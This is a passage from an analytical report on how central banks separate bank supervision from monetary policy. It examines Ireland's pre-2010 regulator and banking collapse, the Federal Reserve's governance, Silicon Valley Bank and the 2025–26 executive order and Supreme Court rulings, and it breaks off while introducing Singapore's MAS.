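The plan for a single regulator grew out of scandals over tax and overcharging rather than concern about the soundness of banks. Banks had let customers hide deposits from the tax authorities, and some had raised interest rates on loans without telling borrowers. Britain was also merging its regulators into the Financial Services Authority. In October 1998 the Irish government decided in principle that one body should oversee both the soundness of almost all financial firms and their treatment of customers.

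The government's advisers disagreed about where to put this body (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, *The Irish Banking Crisis*, 2010). Most wanted a new, independent agency. A minority, made up of a finance ministry official and the central bank's deputy director general, wanted a new division of the central bank, whose head would answer to the governor only on organisational matters such as staff and money. They argued that this would preserve what was already working well.

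The government compromised between the two sides with a 2003 law that created the Central Bank and Financial Services Authority of Ireland, a single legal body with three decision-makers.

| Decision-maker | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| The governor | The central bank's tasks in the euro system, and overall financial stability |
| The Financial Regulator's board | Licensing, prudential supervision and consumer protection |
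| The main board, chaired by the governor | Everything else, including coordination between the two sides |

The main board had 12 members. By law, six of them came from the regulator: its chair, its chief executive and four of its outside directors. By September 2008 seven people sat on both boards, because the central bank's director general had joined the regulator's ten-member board. The regulator's members usually discussed its business before main board meetings and could vote there as a bloc. The most contentious issue was the cost and quality of the services the regulator received, especially its computers.

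The regulator had no funds or balance sheet of its own, so it depended on the central bank for these services. It also took its decisions in the name of the whole institution, and the two sides shared documents freely. They were therefore close together on most of the six elements of separation, with the deciding body as the main exception.

The governor also had considerable powers over the regulator. If a supervisory matter affected financial stability, the regulator had to consult the governor and could act only with the governor's agreement. The governor could send central bank staff to inspect a bank. The governor and the main board could publish guidelines that the regulator had to follow. The ECB had suggested such provisions and encouraged the Irish authorities to use them fully.

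In December 2006 the governor, John Hurley, agreed to the regulator's plan to raise some capital requirements. But Honohan and colleagues found that nobody used the powers to order inspections or issue guidelines between 2003 and the crisis of September 2008.

### The duty to develop the industry

The institution had a second possible conflict of interest. It had to help Ireland's financial industry develop, but only "in such a way as not to affect" its work to keep the financial system stable, as Honohan and colleagues paraphrase the law. Singapore's central bank also has a duty to develop the country's financial sector.

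The limiting clause put stability first but did little to change the incentives. If strict rules drove away a foreign firm, officials would notice at once, whereas a banking crisis seemed remote. The regulator's chair and chief executive joined roadshows to promote Dublin as a financial centre, and presentations to the industry described Irish regulation as user-friendly. From 2007 the regulator's strategic plan included a goal of facilitating innovation and competitiveness.

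Concern for the industry also affected the rules. A 2004 law allowed the regulator to require financial firms to state that they were complying with their legal obligations. When the regulator sounded out industry groups about this in late 2006, they resisted strongly. The Department of Finance asked the regulator not to proceed without further discussion, and the finance minister wanted to assess the effect on competitiveness. The regulator dropped the plan. It also shelved a corporate governance code for banks that it had discussed with them in 2005, though it attributed the delay to forthcoming European rules.

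The promotion objective does not fully explain these retreats, because banks would have lobbied and ministers would have worried about competitiveness without it. But it made considering their arguments part of the regulator's job. A regulator without that duty could have replied that competitiveness was someone else's responsibility.

Officials also feared that stricter capital rules would make Irish banks lose business to foreign banks. The regulator's staff had largely answered this concern by noting that lenders licensed by the regulator did almost all the mortgage lending in Ireland. Losing some of the riskiest property loans to foreign competitors would also have made Irish banks safer.

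### What the supervisors knew

Property-related loans grew from less than 40% of Irish banks' assets before 2002 to more than 60% by 2006. The banks borrowed much of the money abroad, and their net foreign debt rose from 10% of GDP at the end of 2003 to over 60% by early 2008. Anglo Irish Bank, which specialised in lending to property developers, expanded its loans by an average of 36% a year over a decade, and larger banks lowered their lending standards to keep up.

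The number of banking supervisors barely changed, as the figures in Honohan and colleagues show.

| | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and building societies supervised | 80 | 82 |
| Their total assets, in billions of euros | 575 | 1,412 |
| Banking supervisors employed | 44.5 | 48 |
| Assets per supervisor, in billions of euros | 12.9 | 29.4 |

In 2005 a team of three supervised both Bank of Ireland and Anglo Irish Bank, with help from four inspectors who worked across all the banks. By 2008 only 13% of the regulator's staff supervised banks, although the regulator as a whole was not unusually small for the size of the industry. Some of those supervisors were busy introducing new international capital rules.

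Even so, the supervisors found many of the problems. In December 2007 they examined how five banks handled loans to five big property developers. One developer refused to put a statement of personal wealth in writing. One bank underestimated a borrower's debt to another bank by about €1 billion. Another bank had counted more than €100 million it had lent a developer as part of that developer's net worth. The inspectors classed these findings as medium priority, and their closing meetings with the banks lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

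The regulator also knew that banks were breaking its limits on lending to any one sector. *Misjudging Risk* (2011), the report of Peter Nyberg's Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, found that four of the six main Irish lenders had exceeded the limits for property by early 2006. It estimated that keeping to the limits would have reduced the banks' property exposure by some €62 billion, adjusted for risk. The limits had no statutory force and lenders could have found ways around them, but the regulator did not try to enforce them.

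The regulator could fine firms up to €5 million from 2005, but it did not penalise any bank for breaking prudential rules before 2008. In August 2000 a central bank official reported "failings at every level" of one bank, which Honohan and colleagues could not legally name. For the next eight years, supervisors complained, the bank promised to improve, and the same problems returned. Supervisors were sometimes firmer elsewhere. For example, they raised one bank's minimum capital ratio from 9% to 11%.

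### Higher capital requirements, but not by enough

The regulator's most serious attempt to restrain property lending was to raise capital requirements for all banks. In August 2005 its staff proposed a capital surcharge on new mortgages for more than 80% of a property's value, and the surcharge took effect in May 2006. From 2007 the regulator also required more capital against speculative loans to developers. It was the only regulator in the EU to use this option for commercial property.

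Honohan and colleagues use an example to show why this was inadequate. Suppose a property is worth €100 million today. Next year it will be worth €120 million if the boom continues, which has a 75% chance, or €50 million if it ends. A bank lends the developer €70 million at 9% interest. The loan looks cautious because the developer has to provide the other €30 million. But if the boom ends, the bank gets back only €50 million, so its expected return is slightly negative.

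The new rule raised the core capital behind such a loan from 4% to 6% (€2.8 million to €4.2 million), but the bank would lose €20 million in the bad case. Honohan and colleagues calculated that the requirement should have been around 30%. The rule also came too late, because developers made few big speculative deals after mid-2007.

The governor was responsible for the stability of the whole system, but the regulator took the most concrete action to protect it. This complicates the argument that the separation was to blame.

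### Warnings that neither side gave

Between 1997 and 2002 the governor wrote to the heads of banks at least once a year. Some of the letters were blunt, and one from 1998 predicted that banks that relaxed their standards in good times would later suffer bad loans. The letters stopped in November 2002, shortly before the new structure began.

One explanation Honohan and colleagues heard was that writing to banks had become the regulator's job. This is the clearest sign that the separation left a gap in responsibility. The governor and the regulator could have closed the gap by signing a joint letter, so the structure was at most a reason to hesitate, though a convenient one for officials who already disliked alarming the banks.

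The central bank now warned about risks to financial stability mainly through an annual report it produced jointly with the regulator. Staff from both sides drafted it until mid-2005, when the regulator moved its people to other work. After that, central bank economists wrote almost all of it. They could see the regulator's figures on individual banks but had little help interpreting them. Few people connected what the economists knew about the overheated property market with what the supervisors knew about careless bank lending.

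The two sides had opportunities to do so. Senior regulators sat on the committee that steered the report, and the two boards met to discuss the draft. Senior officials also toned down the report's message because they feared being accused of starting a crash. In 2007 they did not publish an update of a model that would have shown house prices to be about 35% too high. The report that November predicted a "soft landing" and described the banks as well placed to withstand shocks.

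An outside check also failed, which suggests that outside reviewers can share an institution's mistaken assumptions. In 2006 an IMF team reviewed Irish supervision and found that it largely met international standards. The team recommended improvements but saw no fundamental weaknesses.

### The guarantee and its cost

By late September 2008, two weeks after the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Anglo Irish Bank was about to run out of cash. On the night of 29 September the government decided to guarantee most of the debts of the main Irish banks. The guarantee covered €365 billion, almost two and a half times Ireland's annual gross national product.

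The Department of Finance led the discussions, and the central bank played a smaller part than one might expect. Officials believed the banks were solvent but short of cash. The supervisors had encouraged this belief by giving the weakest bank fairly favourable assessments until shortly before the crisis. The Commission of Investigation thought that, with better information, the government might have seriously considered a narrower guarantee and a takeover of at least one bank.

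The government nationalised Anglo Irish Bank in January 2009. By May 2010 Honohan and colleagues expected the state to lose around €25 billion on Anglo and Irish Nationwide, a smaller building society that had also lent heavily to developers. The state eventually put about €35 billion into those two and €64 billion into Irish banks altogether. It later recovered part of this by selling its shares in the surviving banks. In November 2010 Ireland had to ask the EU and the IMF for rescue loans.

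### How much the structure mattered

Honohan and colleagues wrote that few people would still defend the 2003 structure, but that it would be hard to show that its complexity had contributed materially to the main failures. They instead blamed excessive deference to banks, including undue concern for the domestic industry; thinly staffed supervision that checked procedures instead of measuring risks; and an unwillingness to act against a popular boom.

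Honohan was governor when the report came out, so he was assessing the institution he ran. But he had not been there during the boom, and in 2002 he had warned that the proposed structure could blur responsibility in a crisis. If he was biased, he had more reason to exaggerate the structure's faults than to excuse them.

Good evidence also supports his conclusion. The regulator inherited both its banking supervisors and its deferential approach from the central bank, so the split cannot have caused that approach. The governor had the power to overrule the regulator on financial stability, but that power is useful only if the two disagree, and both were too optimistic.

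The Commission of Investigation put more emphasis on divided responsibility. It found no record that the central bank had directed the regulator or even tried to. Each side respected the other's independence and assumed the other was doing its job, so less was done than either believed. This was one part of a broader explanation, in which banks also copied one another and officials avoided challenging the consensus. The commission did not think staff shortages were a sufficient excuse, since the banks' regular returns already contained the most important information.

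Klaus Regling and Max Watson, two former IMF officials, carried out a parallel inquiry in 2010 that looked more at the economy. The opening of their report, in Social Justice Ireland's *The Regling-Watson Report*, called the crisis "home-made" in crucial ways. They criticised government budgets for adding to the boom, according to TheStory.ie's *Summary* (2010). They also seem to have been the harshest critics of structure. The Irish Times' *Failures in governance 'not tackled with sufficient steel by regulators'* reported that they heavily criticised both how Ireland had organised regulation and its failure to intervene. But they wanted agencies to confront one another more when discussing risks, which requires some independence on each side.

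A committee of Ireland's parliament held its own banking inquiry and published its conclusions in *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* ("Report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry", Oireachtas, 2016). The report criticised the regulator's "light touch" approach and the central bank's underestimation of risk. It also treated the almost universal and untested belief in a soft landing as a key failure. These criticisms are more about how each side did its job than how the law had divided the work.

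Experience abroad also makes it hard to put most of the blame on the structure. Regulators failed to prevent a crisis in Britain, the United States and Iceland, whose banks lost far more relative to the size of its economy. Britain and Iceland had completely separate regulators, while the US central bank shared supervision with other agencies. The Irish structure may still have contributed, because a single official responsible for both the banks and the wider system would have found it harder to leave the warning to someone else. But the foreign cases suggest that merging the two sides in 2003 would not have been enough without a change in attitude.

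### One commission since 2010

The government announced the merger in June 2009 and published a bill in March 2010, two months before Honohan's team reported. The Central Bank Reform Act 2010 took effect that October. It abolished the regulator's separate board and put both functions under a single Central Bank Commission, chaired by the governor. It also removed the duty to promote the financial services industry. The Department of Finance now runs the government's strategy for attracting international financial firms.

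The remaining internal separation is between departments. The act created one head for central banking and another for financial regulation, both of whom sit on the Commission and answer to the governor. The finance ministry's top official also sits on the Commission, and the minister appoints its outside members. The act also requires another central bank or a similarly qualified body to review the Central Bank's regulatory work at least every four years.

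The merged institution has been more assertive. In 2015 it limited how much most home buyers could borrow relative to their income and the value of the property. Officials had not seriously considered such limits during the boom. In 2022 it fined Bank of Ireland €100.5 million over its treatment of mortgage customers. The new structure may have helped, but so did stronger legal powers and the memory of the crash. The Central Bank has also not yet had to restrain a boom on the same scale.

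The ECB now supervises Ireland's largest banks directly, so the separation principle applies to decisions about them. But Ireland's governor chairs the Commission in Dublin and also votes on euro-area interest rates. A deputy who answers to the governor represents Ireland on the ECB's Supervisory Board. Ireland has replaced a regulator whose board excluded the governor with one that the governor leads.

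## The Federal Reserve: one board for both functions

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) separates banking supervision from monetary policy much less than the ECB or the Bank of England does. The seven members of its Board of Governors write the rules for banks and also hold most of the votes on interest rates. No law requires them to keep the two jobs apart. The Fed's strictest internal separation applies to a third activity, selling payment services to banks. In February 2025 the president distinguished supervision from monetary policy by putting only the Fed's supervision under White House review.

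### Who decides what

The Fed consists of the Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks. The president appoints the governors to 14-year terms with the Senate's consent. The division of power between the governors and the Reserve Banks dates from 1935, when Congress split the Fed's governance between two committees, according to the Mercatus Center's *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance*.

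The Board of Governors regulates banks. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates and has 12 voting members: the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other 11 Reserve Bank presidents in rotation. The Board also controls some interest rates by itself, such as the rate the Fed pays on banks' reserves. But Money and Banking's *Fed division of powers* explains that neither the Board nor the Reserve Banks can lower market rates unless the FOMC acts.

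The same person normally chairs the Board and the FOMC. But the FOMC chooses its own chair, so the two posts could go to different people. *Forget a ‘shadow’ Fed chair* (Ma, 2025) discussed this possibility when the president was pressing the Fed to cut rates.

Congress created the post of vice chair for supervision in 2010. The vice chair is a governor who proposes regulatory policy to the Board and oversees the supervisors, but has only one vote on new rules. The Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners, who inspect banks under authority that the Board delegates. The Fed supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and all bank holding companies, the parent companies of most large banks. Two other federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), supervise the remaining commercial banks.

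Suppose the bank in the earlier worked example, which lost most of its equity when rates rose, is a state-chartered member bank in California. Examiners from the San Francisco Reserve Bank would find the problem and demand a remedy. If the bank did not comply, the Board could take formal action against it. The same governors might vote on interest rates the following week, and so might the president of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, the examiners' ultimate boss.

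### Which elements of separation exist

| Element | Monetary policy | Supervision | How separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal objective | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Mainly the safety and soundness of banks | Different aims, but no rule for when they collide |
| Deciding body | FOMC | Board of Governors | All seven governors sit on both |
| Staff and reporting lines | Economists at the Board and Reserve Banks | A division of the Board, and examiners at the Reserve Banks | Separate staff under the same leaders |
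| Information | Restricted FOMC papers | Confidential bank ratings | Limits on staff, but few on the leaders |
| Money | The Fed's own earnings | The Fed's own earnings | Not separate |
| Outside check | Mainly hearings in Congress | Congress, auditors and courts | Very different |

The Fed also charges large banks for supervision but passes the money to the Treasury, so its supervisors do not depend on banks' fees. Unlike Britain's PRA, they have no income of their own.

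The Fed's monetary policy and bank supervision are most clearly separated in how outsiders check them. *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (Tarullo, 2025) reports that no court has seriously questioned a federal appeals court's 1929 ruling that courts could not review the Fed's monetary policy. Courts do review its bank regulations and enforcement orders, much as they review those of other agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, may examine supervision but not monetary policy. American law therefore already distinguishes the two functions, although largely the same people run both.

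### What confidential bank ratings add to a forecast

The best evidence for letting rate-setters see supervisory information comes from the Fed. In *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?* (1999), Peek, Rosengren and Tootell asked whether confidential bank ratings could improve forecasts of inflation and unemployment, and whether FOMC members used the ratings.

American examiners gave each bank a rating from 1 to 5 for its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. A 5 meant the bank would probably fail. The ratings were secret because publishing a 5 could have caused a run. Governors and Reserve Bank presidents knew the ratings from their supervisory work, but most of the economists who prepared the Greenbook, the staff forecast for FOMC meetings, did not know them.

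Peek and colleagues compared the Greenbook with forecasts from three outside forecasters, looking one to four quarters ahead. They measured the supervisors' information by the share of all bank assets held by banks with a 5 rating, and estimated this equation:

actual outcome = a + b × forecast + c × share in 5-rated banks + d × (share in 5-rated banks, for Greenbook forecasts only) + error

If the forecasters had already taken account of everything in the ratings, *c* would be zero. If only the Fed's staff had done so, *d* would cancel out *c*. *c* was clearly different from zero for unemployment at every horizon, and *d* was close to zero, so the Fed's staff had missed the same information as the other forecasters.

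The effects were large. When the share of assets in 5-rated banks was one percentage point higher, unemployment a year later was more than a quarter of a point above its forecast and inflation was 1.33 points below its forecast. The ratings still helped predict forecast errors after Peek and colleagues added public measures of banks' health, such as capital and bad loans, although the inflation result was then statistically significant only four quarters ahead.

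They also examined individual FOMC votes from 1968 to 1994, using ratings from 1978 onwards. With the staff's economic forecasts held constant, when the share of assets held by 5-rated banks rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, the chance that a member would vote to raise rates fell from nearly 40% to under 10%, and the chance of a vote to cut them rose from under 5% to 23%. The effect remained after they excluded 1988 to 1991, when American banks were in the worst trouble.

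So the limits on information kept the ratings from the forecasters, but the ratings still reached monetary policy through officials who worked on both supervision and monetary policy. At the ECB, the equivalent information could reach monetary policy only under its data-sharing rules or through people who sit on both boards.

Members may instead have voted for lower rates when more banks were close to failing because they wanted to spare those banks. Peek and colleagues point out that the votes moved in the direction that better forecasting required, but financial dominance would have moved them in the same direction. The study did not test whether members reacted more strongly than the forecast errors justified, which one would need to know to tell the two explanations apart.

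There are other reasons for caution. The ratings covered only a few recessions. The equations also used data from the whole period, so a forecaster at the time could not have known how much weight to give the ratings. Two of the three economists worked at the Boston Reserve Bank, which had an interest in keeping its supervisory role. One of them, Eric Rosengren, was in charge of its supervision group by the time he and Peek did a follow-up study.

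The results also do not show that a central bank must supervise banks itself, because the Fed received ratings from the other federal agencies. Peek and colleagues reply that someone has to know how to interpret those ratings. They suspected that supervisors were reluctant to give the largest banks a 5, and found that a 4 for one of the 50 largest banks also helped to predict inflation and FOMC votes. A rate-setter who received only a table of ratings might have missed the significance of a 4 for these banks. The argument is plausible, but secondments or regular meetings between two agencies might also teach rate-setters how to interpret the ratings.

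### The wall around payment services

The Fed's strictest separation rules concern a commercial conflict of interest. The Reserve Banks process payments for banks, and a 1980 law required them to charge for these services and offer them to all deposit-taking institutions. So the Fed competes with private firms, including banks it supervises. A bank might worry that using a rival's payment service would annoy its examiner, or that its examiner would pass its business secrets to the Fed's sales staff.

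The standards that the Federal Reserve (1984) adopted deal with both worries.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Staff | Nobody responsible for payment services may also be responsible for monetary policy, supervision or lending |
| Decisions | The Fed must treat a bank the same whether it is a customer or a competitor |
| Conversations | Payments staff may discuss the other three functions with a bank only in general terms or from public information |
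| Confidential information | It may go to payments staff only for an important supervisory purpose, to protect the payment system or to protect the Reserve Banks' assets |
| Approval | Senior management must agree, and the recipient must need to know |

These rules are stricter than any between the Fed's supervisors and its rate-setters, whom the standards group together. They are also easier to apply, because a salesperson rarely needs to know a bank's rating, while a rate-setter may have good reason to know how many banks are in trouble.

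The separation is weakest at the top because the president and first vice president of each Reserve Bank are exempt from the staff rule. The same two people can therefore be responsible for selling services to a bank, examining it and lending to it. The Fed also enforces the standards itself. Each Reserve Bank's management has the main responsibility for enforcement, internal auditors report to that Bank's board of directors, and the Board of Governors reviews the Reserve Banks and investigates complaints.

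In 2016 GAO examined the Fed's payments business and concluded that its competition with private providers benefited customers. GAO also called for more reviews of whether the Fed calculated its costs accurately, since understating them would let it use its public income to undercut competitors. The finding is reassuring about how the Fed competes, but it is little evidence about whether an examiner has ever passed information to the sales staff.

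### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion in assets. Its customers, mostly technology firms, deposited far more than it could lend, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Between March 2022 and February 2023 the FOMC raised its target rate from almost zero to more than 4.5%. By the end of 2022 the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it showed in its accounts, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

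The bank was a state-chartered member, so the Fed was its main federal supervisor. Examiners noticed many of its weaknesses but acted slowly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how the bank manages its liquidity |
| May 2022 | They criticise its board, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | They lower its management rating, which restricts its growth |
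| October 2022 | They raise concerns about interest-rate risk with senior managers |
| November 2022 | They issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March | Depositors withdraw $42 billion |
| 10 March | Regulators close the bank |

Supervisors issued the formal finding on interest-rate risk eight months after rates began to rise. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for that risk when the bank failed.

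Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. In its summary, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also said that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they found. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* called the assessment damning. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, far more than similar banks.

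The Fed's inspector general, who works inside the institution but has legal protections, must investigate costly bank failures. In September 2023 the inspector general reported that the Fed had not adapted its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank to the bank's rapid growth, and had badly handled the bank's move from one supervisory team to another. The inspector general also found that examiners should have looked harder at the bank's bonds and its reliance on deposits above the insurance limit. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office criticised the Fed for lacking clear rules on when supervisors should escalate a problem.

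Barr also blamed a change of policy in his review. The Fed relaxed its rules for all but the biggest banks in 2019, after Congress passed a law easing them, and the review described a shift towards less assertive supervision, the broadcaster KQED reported. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post in the newsletter bankregblog, called this part of the review the most interesting but also the most nebulous. It is hard to prove that a change in tone made an examiner delay action. Barr was also judging the record of a predecessor, Randal Quarles, whose policies he opposed.

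American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objected that the Fed's review blamed deregulation when it should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own rate rises. This is partly right. Higher rates caused the losses, but most banks survived them, and supervisors were responsible for finding the ones that might not. The objection does point to a gap in the review, which covered only the bank's regulation and supervision and so did not assess how supervision and monetary policy had worked together.

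Barr told Congress that in mid-February 2023, staff briefed the Board on how rising rates were affecting banks and singled out Silicon Valley Bank. The governors therefore had the warning about a month before they next voted on rates. But the warning understated the danger because supervisors did not expect a run, and sharing it with the governors could not make up for that poor assessment.

Knowledge seems to have passed less well from monetary policy to supervision. The FOMC announced each rate increase, so supervisors needed no confidential information to see that rates were rising. Yet in February 2023 the Fed published a severe scenario for that year's stress test of large banks in which short-term rates fell to near zero. Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take the test until 2024, but the scenario suggests that the Fed was not treating higher rates as the main threat to banks. The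 rate-setters had also been wrong, since in March 2021 most FOMC members expected to keep rates near zero until the end of 2023. Supervisors who relied on that forecast would have seen little danger in long-term bonds, although no public evidence shows that any supervisors relied on it.

There is also no sign that the Fed supervised the bank leniently to help monetary policy. In 2022 the rate-setters wanted banks to lend less, so stricter supervision would have suited them.

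The failure was a sharper test of financial dominance than the one the ECB faced that month, because the Fed supervised the bank and its rate rises had helped cause the failure. On 7 March the chair, Jerome Powell, had suggested that the FOMC might speed up its rate rises, and investors came to expect a rise of half a percentage point. On 22 March the FOMC raised rates by a quarter of a point. Powell explained that nervous banks would lend less, which would have some of the same effect as a rate rise.

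The smaller increase could reflect better forecasting or concern for banks. Peek and colleagues' findings support the first explanation without excluding the second. On 12 March the Fed also offered banks loans of up to a year against their bonds, valuing the bonds at face value whatever their market price. This protected banks from having to sell bonds at a loss while the FOMC kept fighting inflation. But it meant the Fed was lending on generous terms to banks whose losses its supervisors had been slow to act on.

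### White House review for one function

On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). Its main argument is that officials with wide executive power, including those at agencies Congress made independent, should answer to an elected president. The order exempts the Fed "in its conduct of monetary policy" but covers its supervision and regulation of financial institutions.

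The order requires agencies to send important draft regulations to a White House office before publishing them. Agency chairs must regularly consult the president's advisers and submit strategic plans for clearance, and each agency must have a White House liaison. The White House budget office must set performance standards for agency heads and may adjust how agencies spend the money Congress gives them. The president and the attorney general decide what the law means for all executive branch employees.

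Some of this has little effect on the Fed, which funds itself and so has no money from Congress to adjust. The rule on draft regulations does not require examiners to submit their findings about individual banks. But capital requirements, stress tests and the size at which banks face stricter rules all depend on regulations.

Before the order, on 6 January 2025, Barr announced that he would resign as vice chair for supervision, a post he had intended to hold until July 2026. There had been reports that Trump might try to remove him, and Barr said a long legal fight would distract the Fed. He kept his seat on the Board, and with it his vote on interest rates.

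Such a fight would have put Powell's position as chair at risk, according to Tarullo, a former governor who led the Fed's supervision after the 2008 crisis. By law, the president may remove a governor only "for cause", which lawyers generally understand to exclude disagreements over policy. The law does not specify whether that protects a governor's position as chair or vice chair. The same provision covers all the leadership posts, so a ruling that Trump could demote Barr might have let him demote Powell too. By resigning as head of supervision, Barr avoided a test of whether Powell, who led monetary policy, was protected.

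Trump then chose Michelle Bowman, a governor who had long criticised the Fed's rules as too burdensome. In October 2025 she announced plans to cut the Board's supervision and regulation staff by about 30%, to around 350 people, not counting examiners at the Reserve Banks, by the end of 2026. She had completed a reorganisation of the unit by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026).

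In October 2026 Bowman announced further changes to supervision (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The Fed is regrouping its supervision into five regions and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Barr's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure had drawn the opposite lesson, that mid-sized banks needed tougher standards. The regrouping might weaken the Reserve Bank presidents' control of examiners, depending on who the new regional leaders answer to. That would separate supervision a little more from the people who vote on rates.

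Not all of this is due to the executive order. Presidents have always chosen the Fed's leaders, and Bowman would probably have favoured lighter supervision without the order. But Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in Notice & Comment's *The Uncertain Future of Fed Independence After Trump v. Cook* that the Fed has in practice given up much of its independence over supervision to the Treasury. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair in 2026, told senators that the Fed's independence is strongest in monetary policy and does not extend to all its other work, including bank supervision. The Fed's leadership thus accepts much of the order's distinction between monetary policy and supervision.

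### What the Supreme Court decided

An executive order is hard to enforce against officials the president cannot dismiss. In August 2025 Trump tried to remove a governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. Cook sued and stayed in office.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it ruled by 5 to 4 that Fed governor Lisa Cook could remain in office while her case continued. It upheld Fed governors' protection from dismissal at will and said that the president must give a governor notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. Mueller's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* (2026) reports both votes.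 The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the new general rule.

The majority based the exception on history, arguing that the first national banks, which Congress created from 1791, showed that the country's founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. That reasoning does not obviously protect bank supervision, which other federal agencies also carry out. In a footnote, the majority upheld the Fed "as currently structured and with its existing enforcement authorities", but warned that Congress might not be able to give it new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

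Lawyers disagree about how much the footnote settles. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* says the footnote appears to protect governors in all their current regulatory work. Margaret Tahyar, a banking lawyer, said the court had deliberately left regulation and supervision undecided, according to Davis Polk's *Margaret Tahyar addresses Fed questions about SCOTUS decision with American Banker*. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that Justice Barrett, dissenting, listed questions the majority had left open. In *What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence?*, Campbell (2026) expected the tension between the two rulings to lead to more lawsuits.

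The Brookings reading fits the footnote's wording better, since "existing enforcement authorities" can hardly refer to interest rates. But a footnote is a weak basis for the independence of a large banking supervisor, especially when its chair does not claim that independence.

### Whether the line helped or hurt

Once everyone accepts that an agency has two separable functions, a government can take control of one and promise to leave the other alone. Trump's executive order did this in a single paragraph. Claiming control of the whole Fed would have included control of interest rates, which would probably have alarmed investors. Exempting interest rates made the order much less controversial.

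The reply is that the line protected what mattered most, the setting of interest rates. Politicians have a strong incentive to lower rates before an election, and the Supreme Court justified its exception by the need to prevent this. There is also a democratic case for treating supervision differently. In an earlier post for Notice & Comment, Steele called supervision inherently political because it affects who gets credit and how much power banks have. Goodhart and Schoenmaker likewise saw a stronger case for government control when taxpayers pay for bank failures.

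Tarullo thinks the line cannot be maintained while the same governors do both jobs. Suppose a governor votes against looser capital rules in March and against a rate cut in April, and the president dismisses that governor in May, citing the capital rules. A court would have to work out which vote was the real reason, and that may be hard because capital rules and interest rates both affect lending. Even if the capital rules were the real reason, the president would get to appoint a new rate-setter. Vigna (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's not-quite-as-independent independence*, similarly warned that the president might use the Fed's regulatory role as a wedge against it.

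*Trump v. Cook* partly answers Tarullo, because the court said judges should ask whether a stated cause is genuine or an excuse for finding a more congenial replacement. But the case also shows that an attack on the Fed need not involve supervision, since Trump's stated reason for removing Cook had nothing to do with bank rules.

The White House distinguished between the Fed's two functions even though they share a Board and have little separation inside the Fed. The distinction therefore did not come from an internal line, as the argument against such lines assumes. The shared Board is the supervisors' best legal protection, because the president can't easily dismiss a governor over bank regulation when that governor also votes on interest rates. If Congress had given supervision to a separate board, like the one Ireland had, *Slaughter* suggests that the president could have dismissed its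 members at will.

That protection has not kept supervisory policy independent in practice. The president could change it by choosing the chair and the vice chair for supervision, and by making the previous vice chair uncomfortable enough to give up the position. In early December 2026 Cook was still a governor, and *Who really controls the Fed board?* (Williams, 2026) had reported in June that Powell was staying on the Board. Both could vote against Bowman's rules, but Bowman directed the supervisors' daily work.

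The Washington Post's *Save the Federal Reserve’s independence by splitting the agency* (2025) proposed moving the Fed's other functions elsewhere to protect monetary policy. Tarullo prefers to protect governors in everything they do, but accepted that if the courts refused to allow this, a split might become the only legal way to keep monetary policy independent. The case for a split is weaker after *Trump v. Cook*, because the court has protected the combined institution for now. A split would also put supervision fully under the president and make rate-setters depend on another agency for the bank ratings that Peek and colleagues found useful.

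## Singapore: one authority that develops and supervises the financial sector

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank, the supervisor of almost all its financial firms and the agency that promotes it as a financial centre. Ireland's central bank also had a duty to develop the financial industry until 2010, and the country's banks collapsed. Singapore's banks have not, which makes MAS the most encouraging example of an agency that does both jobs, although it has been slow to act against money laundering. But MAS does little to separate the two jobs, and government ministers oversee both. A capable and well-funded civil service explains the good record at least as well as the structure does.

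### What the law asks of MAS

The Law Revision Commission's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* (1970), which created MAS, gives it four "principal objects". In the version in force from August 2021, they read as follows:

| Task | Wording in the act |
|---|---|
| Monetary policy | "to maintain price stability conducive to sustainable growth of the economy" |
| Supervision | "to foster a sound and reputable financial centre and to promote financial stability" |
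| Reserves | "to ensure prudent and effective management of the official foreign reserves of Singapore" |
| Development | "to grow Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre" |

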